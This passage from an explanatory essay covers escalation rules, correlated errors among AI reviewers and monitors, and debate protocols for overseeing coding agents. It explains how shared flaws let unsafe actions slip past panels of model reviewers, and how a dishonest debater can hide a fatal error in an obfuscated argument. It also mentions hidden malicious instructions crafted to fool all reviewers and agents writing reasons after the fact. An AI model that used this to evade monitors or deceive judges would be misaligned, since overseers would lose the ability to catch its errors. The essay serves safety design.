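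The method did worse than counting votes (0.766 against 0.796) on a set of science questions where the agents were already right 96% of the time. It had too few errors to learn from. This is a concern for coding agents, whose serious mistakes are probably much rarer.

Jiang's results also make convergent disagreement harder to interpret. On yes-or-no questions with a 3 to 2 vote, the majority was right 60% of the time when both sides shared most of their evidence and diverged late, but in only two of eight cases when they shared little. Jiang treats shared evidence as grounds for trusting the majority, while Wawer and Chudziak think the best time to call in a human is when agents give similar reasons but reach different verdicts. Both could be right, since Jiang's questions had correct answers and the moderation cases often depended on values. But a designer would then need to know which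 kind of question the agents face before interpreting their disagreement, and comparing their reasons was supposed to be the way to find out.

When Jiang replaced two of the five Qwen agents with a smaller Llama model, the team split less often, but counting votes became a better guide to errors on both question sets tested. On one set, the AUROC of vote counting rose from 0.798 to 0.881. This is good evidence against judging a team by how much it disagrees.

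### Predicting that a team will fail

An agent's uncertainty can also be a warning before the team reaches a verdict. Barbi, Yoran and Geva tested this with a detective game in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025). One agent knew what the culprit looked like, the other knew what every suspect looked like, and they had to exchange messages to identify the culprit. A wrong accusation ended the game, so one confused agent could make the whole team fail. "Rogue" in the title means an agent likely to cause failure, not one with its own goals.

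At each turn, a monitor examined how the agent's probabilities were spread over the words it might use to name a suspect. The monitor had learned from 210 finished games which patterns tended to precede failure. When the predicted chance of success fell too low, the system restarted the game before the agent could act.

With Qwen-2.5-72B, the team won 60% of games without the monitor and 70% with the monitor and one restart allowed. Getting a second try could explain part of that gain, but most of it came from restarting at the right time, since the team won only 62% with the monitor that had performed worst in earlier tests. The largest gain in any version of the game was 17.4 percentage points. In a second game, where agents shared a stock of fish, the stock survived in 55% of runs, up from 35%, though this estimate is rough because there were only 20 test games.

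The researchers also read 50 cases in which the monitor had intervened and found a real problem in 76%, most often an agent passing on false information. The monitor was far more precise than the two reviewers' splits, but the teams it monitored also failed far more often. Barbi and colleagues note that collecting labeled failures can be expensive when each failure does real damage.

Their intervention was a restart, which uses only computing time. A system that can easily try again might reasonably do so at the first sign of confusion and call in a human only when a second attempt also looks likely to fail.

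### What a mistake costs

The stakes enter through a simple comparison. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_r the cost of a review. Acting costs p × c_w on average, while asking costs c_r whether or not the action was wrong. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

$$p\,c_w > c_r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c_r}{c_w}$$

If an error costs 200 units and a review costs 5, the system should ask for review when the chance of error is above 5/200, or 2.5%. Acting without review costs 2 units on average at a 1% chance of error and 20 units at 10%. *Act or Escalate?* proves that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost, as long as the probabilities are accurate. The rule also assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly and that the cost per review stays the same however many there are.

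Applied to the two reviewers from the earlier example, who judged 10,000 actions of which 20 were unsafe, the rule gives:

| Outcome | Share unsafe | A review pays off if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 76% | 1.3 reviews |
| Reviewers split | 1.6% | 62 reviews |
| Both pass | 0.008% | about 12,000 reviews |

If an error costs 200 units and a review costs 5, an error costs as much as 40 reviews, which is too little to justify escalating splits between these reviewers. If a review takes one minute, a person should look at a split when a mistake would lose more than about an hour of work. When a mistake would lose more than 200 hours, as the loss of a company's shared code easily could, a person should also look at actions that both reviewers passed. This is the strongest argument for putting the stakes ahead of the amount of disagreement, because no measure of disagreement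 would flag those actions.

High stakes also leave little room for overconfidence. In the 200-unit example, a model should act only if it is at least 97.5% likely to be right. If it overestimates its accuracy by three percentage points, it will act when it is only 94.5% likely to be right. The expected loss from acting is then 11 units, more than twice the loss from asking.

Language models don't apply this rule reliably by themselves. *Act or Escalate?* (April 2026) tested models using records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. The researchers gave a model a case and told it how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases. They then asked the model for its own prediction and whether to act on that prediction or escalate. They used the answers to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

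The eight models' thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. A threshold of 53% makes sense if an error is about twice as bad as a review, and 91% makes sense if it is about 11 times as bad. Either could suit some job, but an operator who swaps one model for another could change the escalation policy without noticing.

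The models were also overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one group of loan cases and 27 points too high on one group of online comments.

Models can evidently learn to weigh expected costs when deciding whether to escalate, but they still need a trustworthy probability that the prediction is right. After training to work through those costs, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes about when to escalate, even on film choices, which it had not seen in training. But the prompt still included the prediction's likely accuracy. Without that figure, the model supplied its own, usually too high, and its decisions were right about 84% of the time. When an error cost four times as much as a review, they were right only 48%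 to 68% of the time.

### A budget for wrong actions

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, estimate that probability from past cases. The operator first sets a budget β, the largest acceptable chance that the system acts and is wrong. Three different models then debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system averages their probabilities and records the leading answer's probability and its lead over the runner-up. It looks up past questions with similar values and checks how often the leading answer was correct. If a cautious estimate of that rate is high enough, the system acts. Otherwise the debate continues, and if the estimate is still too low after the fourth round, the question goes to a person.

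The cautious estimate is

$$L = \hat{q} - b - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(12/\delta)}{2k}}$$

Here q̂ is the share of the k most similar past cases in which the leading answer was right, and b allows for differences between those cases and the new one. The last term allows for luck in a small sample. The 12 comes from four rounds and three choices of k (128, 256 or 512), since each combination is another chance to be lucky. The system acts when L reaches 1 − α, where

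$$\beta = \delta + \alpha + \varepsilon$$

In this budget, δ covers the chance that the estimates are too high because of an unlucky sample, α covers the risk that remains when the system acts, and ε covers what the system loses by reducing a debate to two numbers. Wang and colleagues set δ to 3% and ε to 2%. A budget of 10% would then leave 5% for α, so L would have to reach 95%.

The chance of acting wrongly provably stays within the budget if new cases resemble past ones and the allowances b and ε are large enough. The tests provided with the proof can expose some violations of these assumptions, but passing them doesn't prove that the assumptions are true.

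On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the system acted on 71% of questions and was right on 94% of those. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it acted on 84% and was right on 96% of those. On four of the six tests, it used only 9% to 12% of its budget for wrong actions, but the budgets were generous. On all six, the budget exceeded the error rate from never asking a human, so staying within it is weak evidence that the system is safe. For the reasoning tasks, the budget was 33%, although acting on every final answer would have been wrong only about 8% of the time.

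When tuned to act on the same share of questions, a plain cut-off on the models' average confidence did about as well as Wang and colleagues' method. Accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points in these comparisons, which also included a more complex learned rule. The researchers acknowledge this and say their method's advantage is that it turns a stated budget into a rule before deployment, without a separate search for the best cut-off on each task.

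The formula also shows how hard it is to certify that errors are rare. With 512 similar cases, the allowance for luck is about 7.6 percentage points, so L can't exceed roughly 92% even if the leading answer was right every time. The 200-unit example requires 97.5%, which would take about 4,800 similar cases without an error, and more if b is above zero. With these settings, the system would send every such decision to a person, which is safe but takes a lot of reviewers' time.

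### New situations and unwritten reasons

Methods that interpret written reasons depend on those reasons at least partly reflecting how the agent reached its verdict. *Knowing When to Escalate* lists among its limitations that an agent might reach a verdict first and then produce a plausible justification. Two agents could then write similar reasons for verdicts they reached in different ways. The problem may grow, since the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Methods that use only verdicts or probabilities avoid this weakness, but they can't distinguish a factual gap from a clash of values.

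Any method that learns from past cases may be unreliable when an agent meets a situation unlike any of them. The evidence that such methods work in new situations is encouraging but narrow. Jiang's method kept its average AUROC when it learned from three sets of questions and was tested on a fourth, and the detective-game monitor still helped when the number of suspects changed. But these tests used new questions in a familiar format and new sizes of the same game. A coding agent might get access to a new tool, or work for a company where "clean up" means something else. Its chance of error could then rise while the estimate based on its old record stayed low.

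The stakes are often easier to judge than the probability of error. An operator could therefore require permission for a short list of irreversible actions, however confident the agents are. Wawer and Chudziak's override for high-risk cases works this way. Estimates of error would then matter mainly for the many actions where a mistake is tolerable and the system can learn from it.

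## The view that agreement proves little because models fail together

In the 1980s Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area. When the programs gave different results, the signals turned red. Disagreement therefore triggered a safe default instead of a call to a human. This works well when only one program is at fault, but if both wrongly cleared a train to proceed, the signal would stay green.

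The argument against relying on disagreement is that sub-agents can make the same mistakes. How much this matters depends on how often components fail together, and engineers had evidence about that long before language models existed.

### Programs and sensors that failed together

The railway used a form of N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and a computer compares the results or takes a vote. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to write. The promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both would fail on only one input in a million.

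In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system and accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They ran all the programs on a million random cases and checked the results against a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

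Some pairs of programs had failures that overlapped almost completely. One program failed 97 times, and a program from the other university failed on 94 of the same cases. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on the same case 0.2 times in a million cases.

People working separately tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The programmers' shared faults did not come from the specification. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Even the programmer with the most experience of such systems made some of the same mistakes as others.

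The result is less damaging to a disagreement alarm than to a vote. Each case produced 241 intermediate and final results, and a program failed if any of them was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail on the same case with different outputs, which a comparison would expose. Knight and Leveson did not report how often the wrong outputs matched. They warned that the findings might not extend to other programs, and said that N-version programming could still help if designers allowed for dependent failures.

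Aviation provides a deadlier precedent. Airliners such as the Airbus A320 carry three small vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall. Three days before XL Airways Germany Flight 888T in November 2008, workers rinsed the aircraft without covering these sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the flight. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) quotes the French investigators' findings that the two sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, both at roughly 4 degrees, and that the monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

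About 40 minutes later, the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to check that its automatic stall protection worked. The protection relied on the frozen sensors and never activated. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the stall warning that finally sounded came from the third sensor. BEA's *Information Sheet I*, a summary from the French investigators, records that the crew lost control and all seven people on board died. The sensors were only part of the cause, because the crew had also improvised the check at about 3,000 feet instead of the recommended 14,000.

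Accounts of the crash often add that the flight computers outvoted the working sensor, though the findings Albright quotes do not mention a vote. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by the German investigators, documents one in a similar failure six years later. Two sensors on an Airbus A321 from Bilbao froze at almost the same angle. The flight computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject one that strays too far, so they rejected the third. The stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute.

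The fault message named the third sensor too. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary, and the crew did so, without effect. The technicians didn't suspect that the two agreeing sensors had frozen until they looked at the actual readings. The crew then switched off the data unit for one of those two sensors, regained normal control and landed safely.

On the A321, the sensors disagreed and the computers followed the majority. Calling a human at every split would be safer than letting two sub-agents overrule a third. But the human would also need to see the evidence behind each verdict, because an alarm that only names the dissenting sub-agent can point to the only one that is right. On Flight 888T, the two sensors failed together and agreed, so comparing them could not reveal the fault.

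### When two reviewers miss the same actions

The earlier example with two reviewers and 10,000 actions assumed independent errors. Each reviewer missed 20% of the 20 unsafe actions and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. To drop the assumption, let r be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always miss the same actions. If each misses a share m of unsafe actions, then

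$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m), \qquad \Pr(\text{split}) = 2(1-r)\,m(1-m)$$

With r at 0.6, the share of unsafe actions that both reviewers miss is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. The table also uses a correlation of 0.6 for their false alarms, since reviewers that miss the same unsafe actions probably also flag the same safe ones.

| Outcome | Unsafe, independent | Unsafe, correlated | Safe, independent | Safe, correlated |
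|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 12.8 | 14.7 | 4.0 | 121.4 |
| Reviewers split | 6.4 | 2.6 | 391.2 | 156.5 |
| Both pass | 0.8 | 2.7 | 9,584.8 | 9,702.2 |

The number of unsafe actions that both reviewers approve more than triples, from 0.8 to 2.7, while the number they disagree on falls from 6.4 to 2.6. One reviewer alone would miss 4 of the 20, and the second reviewer catches about 1.3 of those 4, instead of 3.2.

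An operator might even mistake the change for an improvement. The number of splits falls from about 398 to 159, so people get fewer interruptions. The share of splits that turn out to be unsafe stays at 1.6%, because splits on safe and unsafe actions both shrink by the same factor, 1 − r. The one clue in the records is that only 11% of the actions both reviewers flag are now unsafe, down from 76%.

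Correlation also lowers the stakes at which a person should check an action that both reviewers passed. The check is now worthwhile if a mistake would be as bad as losing the time needed for about 3,600 reviews, down from 12,000. At one minute per review, that is 60 hours of work instead of 200.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. The variance of one reviewer's error is a measure of how much it fluctuates from case to case. Averaging n independent errors divides the variance by n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times larger than that. Asking how many independent reviewers would have the same variance gives the effective number of votes:

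$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

| Correlation | 2 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 9 reviewers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The last column is 1/r, the upper limit for a panel of any size. At a correlation of 0.6, an unlimited number of reviewers is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

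This formula describes how well an average or a vote cancels errors. It is a poorer guide to silent failures, which depend on the chance that everyone misses the same action. Suppose that 1% of unsafe actions exploit a flaw that all reviewers share, such as a false belief about what "clean up" authorizes. Every reviewer misses these. On the other 99%, each reviewer independently misses a share q. The chance that all n reviewers miss an unsafe action is then

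$$0.01 + 0.99\,q^n$$

| Reviewers | All miss, no shared flaw | All miss, 1% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.00% |

Here q is 20%. The second through fifth reviewers are all valuable, but no number of reviewers can get the miss rate below 1%. With five reviewers, the shared flaw causes 97% of the silent misses.

This flaw would hardly show up in the usual measurements. In the example, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is only about 0.04, and five reviewers have 4.3 effective votes. A designer could measure that correlation, conclude the panel was nearly independent, and expect a miss rate about 30 times too low. A small average correlation is therefore weak evidence that silent failures are rare.

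Shared flaws may also cause models to fail together in the cases where failure does the most harm. Someone who hides a malicious instruction in a file has a reason to look for wording that fools every reviewer, whereas ordinary mistakes aren't chosen to exploit the reviewers' shared flaws. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, compare correlated errors to adversarial transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool others that have learned similar features.

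### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

The largest measurements suggest that language models are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the company HuggingFace (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Looking only at shared errors avoids mistaking accuracy for similarity, since two good models often agree because both are right.

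When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Two Helm models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links them.

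When two models both get a question wrong, comparing their answers exposes the error only if they chose different wrong answers, which happened in 40% of joint errors on Helm. Two reviewers that can only pass or flag a command always agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer. Shared failures would be more likely to show up as disagreement if reviewers had to state what the command will do, which branches it will delete and who authorized it.

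Kim and colleagues also looked for what makes models' errors similar. On HuggingFace, models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, and models from the same company about 7 points more often. On Helm, being from the same company raised agreement by only 2 points, while a typical increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Choosing models from different vendors therefore helps, but may not help much on its own.

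Similarity affects reviewers that judge another model's work too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure of shared errors that subtracts the overlap expected by chance:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and the expected overlap is the share that independent models of the same accuracy would have. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance (0.81 + 0.01). If they match on 90%, k is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The image classifiers described earlier, whose disagreement rate equaled their error rate, would score 0.44 at that accuracy. Goel and colleagues' version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability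 each model gives to each answer.

They then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without access to the correct answers. Even after controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%. A coding agent's reviewer may likewise be most lenient with an agent that makes the same mistakes it would.

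A panel of nine worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective number of votes among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each of the 1,000 items, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models had 2.18 effective votes. Two other sets of items gave 2.35 and 2.48, and human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

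Majority voting was right on 72% of the items, almost exactly as often as the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The simulation allowed for differences in item difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, but these explained only 7% of the gap. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

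All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 91% of them, which leaves about 29 wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on nearly 100%. This is the best evidence here that unanimity can mislead, but the same figures also support using disagreement as an alarm. They imply that the majority was wrong on about 37% of the items where any judge dissented, four times the rate on unanimous items. Escalating every item with a dissent would have caught about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would have sent 68% of all items to a human.

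All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but they gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of them. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong answers, so an alarm based on disagreement would have gone off.

Kohli's test probably exaggerates the problem for clear-cut actions. Half of its items were deliberately chosen because they had divided human annotators, so some of the models' "errors" were defensible readings. People can also reasonably disagree about whether deleting a branch is safe, but not about whether publishing a password is. But the judges in the test answered separately, whereas agents that talk to one another can pass errors on.

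### Asking the same model again

Self-consistency, a method that needs less compute, takes the most common answer from repeated samples of one model, so the errors all come from that model. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 25 answers per question from each of five open models. The questions covered general facts, common sense, expert-level problems and forecasts of events after the models' training. They combined the answers by majority vote, by votes weighted by confidence and by three other rules, both within one model and across all five.

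No rule was consistently more accurate than asking once, and on the forecasts every rule did about as well as guessing. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases, so the models mostly gave the same answer in different words.

The rule most relevant to shared errors selects an answer that is more popular than the voters expected. It can find the right answer when only a minority know it, provided they also know that most others don't. On the small set of expert-level questions, the rule was wrong so often that reversing it gave the right answer 80% of the time. On other sets the reversed rule did no better than chance, so a designer could not rely on reversing it.

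The results were more favorable in mathematics. When each model answered every problem in a standard set 200 times, its most common answer was right on 74% to 96% of problems, depending on the model. On the problems where that answer was wrong, a single mistake accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong answers. At those rates, if a model always gets a problem wrong, three attempts would all produce that same mistake between 27% and 66% of the time, and a check for disagreement would then miss the error.

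Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of different models agreed more often than expected by chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The measure adjusts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for one letter can't explain the result. Models evidently respond to the same input in similar ways even when they have no relevant knowledge. The experiment doesn't show whether this similarity extends to judgments about dangerous commands.

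### Whether better models share more errors

If models' errors become more correlated as capability rises, disagreement will become a weaker safeguard just as people hand more work to AI. Goel and colleagues found that popular models made more similar mistakes as they improved. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on both leaderboards and in a separate task where 20 models rated job applicants. The pattern held after they accounted for whether models came from the same company and, on HuggingFace, whether they shared an architecture.

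Models may fail together because they were trained similarly or, less worryingly, because they have stopped making easy mistakes. As models improve, the questions they still miss are disproportionately those with a tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key. Two perfect models would share every "error" that a faulty key produced. Roughly half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs appeared in more than one version, and they suggested that testing may have removed the faults peculiar to one programmer and left the subtle ones that many programmers make.

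The studies also cover models that are now well over a year old, so the trend may not hold for the systems in use in late 2026. The trend seems likely enough for designers to plan for it, but too uncertain to extrapolate.

Even if the trend continues, better models can make a system safer while making its disagreement alarm less useful. Compare two hypothetical pairs of reviewers:

| | Each misses 20%, correlation 0.4 | Each misses 5%, correlation 0.8 |
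|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions that both miss | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| Unsafe actions that split the pair | 19.2% | 1.9% |
| Share of one reviewer's misses that the other repeats | 52% | 81% |

The better pair lets through less than half as many unsafe actions, even though its errors are more correlated. But disagreements between its reviewers reveal very few of those actions, and each reviewer misses four out of five of the other's mistakes. An operator would gain little by continuing to pay for the second reviewer.

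### Choosing reviewers that fail differently

Defenders of disagreement as a signal can reply that designers can choose reviewers whose errors are less correlated. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. If each reviewer misses 20% of unsafe actions, a pair at the low end would let about 1.3 of 20 unsafe actions through, compared with 2.7 for a pair at the high end. The experiment that replaced two of five Qwen agents with a smaller Llama model also supports this reply, because counting votes became a better guide to errors.

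Models can also differ in what they have learned. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, a strong model was trained on a weaker model's labels, and it improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. But a model that differs from the others can also be less accurate, and a reviewer that differs because it is often wrong mainly adds false alarms.

Of the available reviewers, a person may be the most different from a model. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the human testers' misses and the classifier's had a correlation of roughly 0.09, much lower than the correlation between Kohli's models. However, the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, probably because many of them weren't paying attention. Inattention has little to do with which commands a classifier finds difficult, so it would lower the correlation without making the testers better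 reviewers.

Choosing reviewers whose errors are weakly correlated requires knowing which unsafe actions each one misses, and real cases are scarce. Anthropic had 52 in its test of Claude Code's classifier. If two reviewers each miss 20% of cases, we would expect both to miss about 2 of the 52 if their errors were independent, and about 7 if the correlation were 0.6. Chance could obscure much of that difference. Designers can plant unsafe actions to get more data, but only about dangers they have thought of.

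Rare shared flaws are even harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that fewer than one unsafe action in a thousand gets past both of two reviewers, a designer would have to plant about 3,000 unsafe actions and see at least one reviewer catch every one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Few coding agents need to be that reliable, but the same difficulty would apply to AI systems that do, including monitors for misaligned behavior.

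Chance differences among programmers or vendors may therefore be too weak a basis for trust. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for ways redundant parts could all fail together and change the design to prevent those failures, rather than assuming the parts will fail separately. For AI reviewers, this could mean giving one reviewer the user's original request and another only the command and a list of what it would change. If the coding agent has misdescribed the request, a reviewer that never sees the description can't pick up the mistake from it.

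### Checking against something other than a model's opinion

An outside check avoids the problem of shared beliefs because it tests answers against something other than the models' judgment. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that extra samples help in mathematics and programming because a proof checker or a test can reject wrong answers. If every sample is wrong, the checker can still reject them all, whereas a panel of models that share the error would approve the wrong answer.

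In the branch-deletion example, a program could list the branches that match the pattern, along with where each is stored and when it was last changed. If the list includes work from that morning on the company's server, the system has a reason to stop even though both reviewers approved the command. Retrieved evidence, such as the company's written deletion policy, could serve the same purpose. However, the check has to test the disputed assumption, and a program that can find out how old a branch is still can't determine whether the user meant to include it.

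Outside checks can also contain the same mistakes they are supposed to catch. If the agent that misread "old branches" also writes the test, the test will pass when the command deletes the wrong branches. And Knight and Leveson's programs still had 45 faults between them after each had passed 200 tests.

On Flight 888T, a check against an unrelated source produced a warning after comparing the two frozen sensors had not. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel burned. The frozen sensors made the first figure wrong, so the two figures diverged and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew didn't notice it.

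## The view that disagreement should be provoked through debate

Two reviewers can approve the same bad action because neither has much reason to look for what is wrong with it. One response is to reward an agent for finding flaws in another agent's work, rather than waiting for disagreement to arise. If a capable critic would be rewarded for exposing a flaw and still raises none, there is probably no flaw that it could have demonstrated.

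This idea underlies debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), mainly as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge alone.

### How the 2018 proposal works

Two agents, ideally copies of one model so that they are equally strong, receive a question or a proposed action. Each commits to an answer, and then they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each does best by exposing the other's errors.

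A complete case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one branch. An agent that abandons its point for a new one loses, so the dispute narrows until it is simple enough for the judge to check.

Debate can narrow a disagreement about a long calculation to a single step. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a million-step calculation, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice has to state the intermediate result at the halfway point. If her final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this within that half, and after 20 rounds they disagree about one step, which the judge checks.

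Irving and colleagues made the point general with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out on a question q. In a debate with one statement from each side, Alice wins if

$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, she has some statement x that survives every possible reply y. Without Bob's reply, the judge can settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger than NP. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Real agents don't play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offered the result only as an analogy.

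The proposal depends on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They illustrate it with a photograph that only the debaters can see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat and points to its green eye. Bob, who has called it a dog, says the green patch is grass, but there is no green just above or below it, as there should be if he were right. Each debater may also reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice states a pixel's color and Bob doesn't reveal that pixel to prove her wrong, he has in effect admitted that she is right.

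The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits and a neural network as the judge. When the judge saw six random pixels of a digit, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. Much of the benefit therefore came from making both sides commit to a claim before arguing.

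### A proposed database change

Suppose a coding agent, Alice, proposes to delete a column of old email addresses from a company's customer database and claims that no running program uses it. Two ordinary reviewers might search the current code, find no mention of the column and approve. An opposing agent, Bob, who is rewarded only for showing that the deletion would cause harm, has a reason to look further.

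Bob objects that the monthly billing program reads the column. Alice replies that the programmers switched billing to a new column in March, and shows the change in the code. Bob answers that nobody installed the March version on the billing server. The judge now only has to look up one version number. If the server still runs the older program, Bob wins, and the judge has stopped a harmful deletion without reading the code or knowing how billing works. This example is modeled on a code review example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025).

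However, the version number settles only the last point. If the server runs the March version, Alice wins, even if another program that Bob overlooked still needs the column. The judge's check is reliable evidence that the whole deletion is safe only if Bob has picked his best objection.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob may also know that Alice is wrong but be unable to show where. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this an obfuscated argument.

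Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Both agents know from a fast test that the number has factors, but the test doesn't reveal them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. To refute her, Bob has to pick a range that does, which would mean factoring the number. This is so hard that common encryption depends on it. Bob therefore loses the debate, even though both agents know that Alice's claim is false.

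Something similar could happen with a large software change. Suppose Alice proposes moving the company to a new database and supports the plan with a thousand plausible claims about individual programs. Each claim takes a day to check. Bob might have good statistical reasons to expect something to break. But if he has to name the program that will break and guesses wrong, the judge sees his objection fail and may trust the plan more than if nobody had objected.

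### Protocols designed to prevent obfuscation

One solution is to require an argument with no hidden parts. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed stays the same however long the task is. But the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. For the database move, that would mean documenting why every program will still work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own computation is short, and that breaking it into parts can bring obfuscation back.

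In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. Instead, he gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off his probability is.

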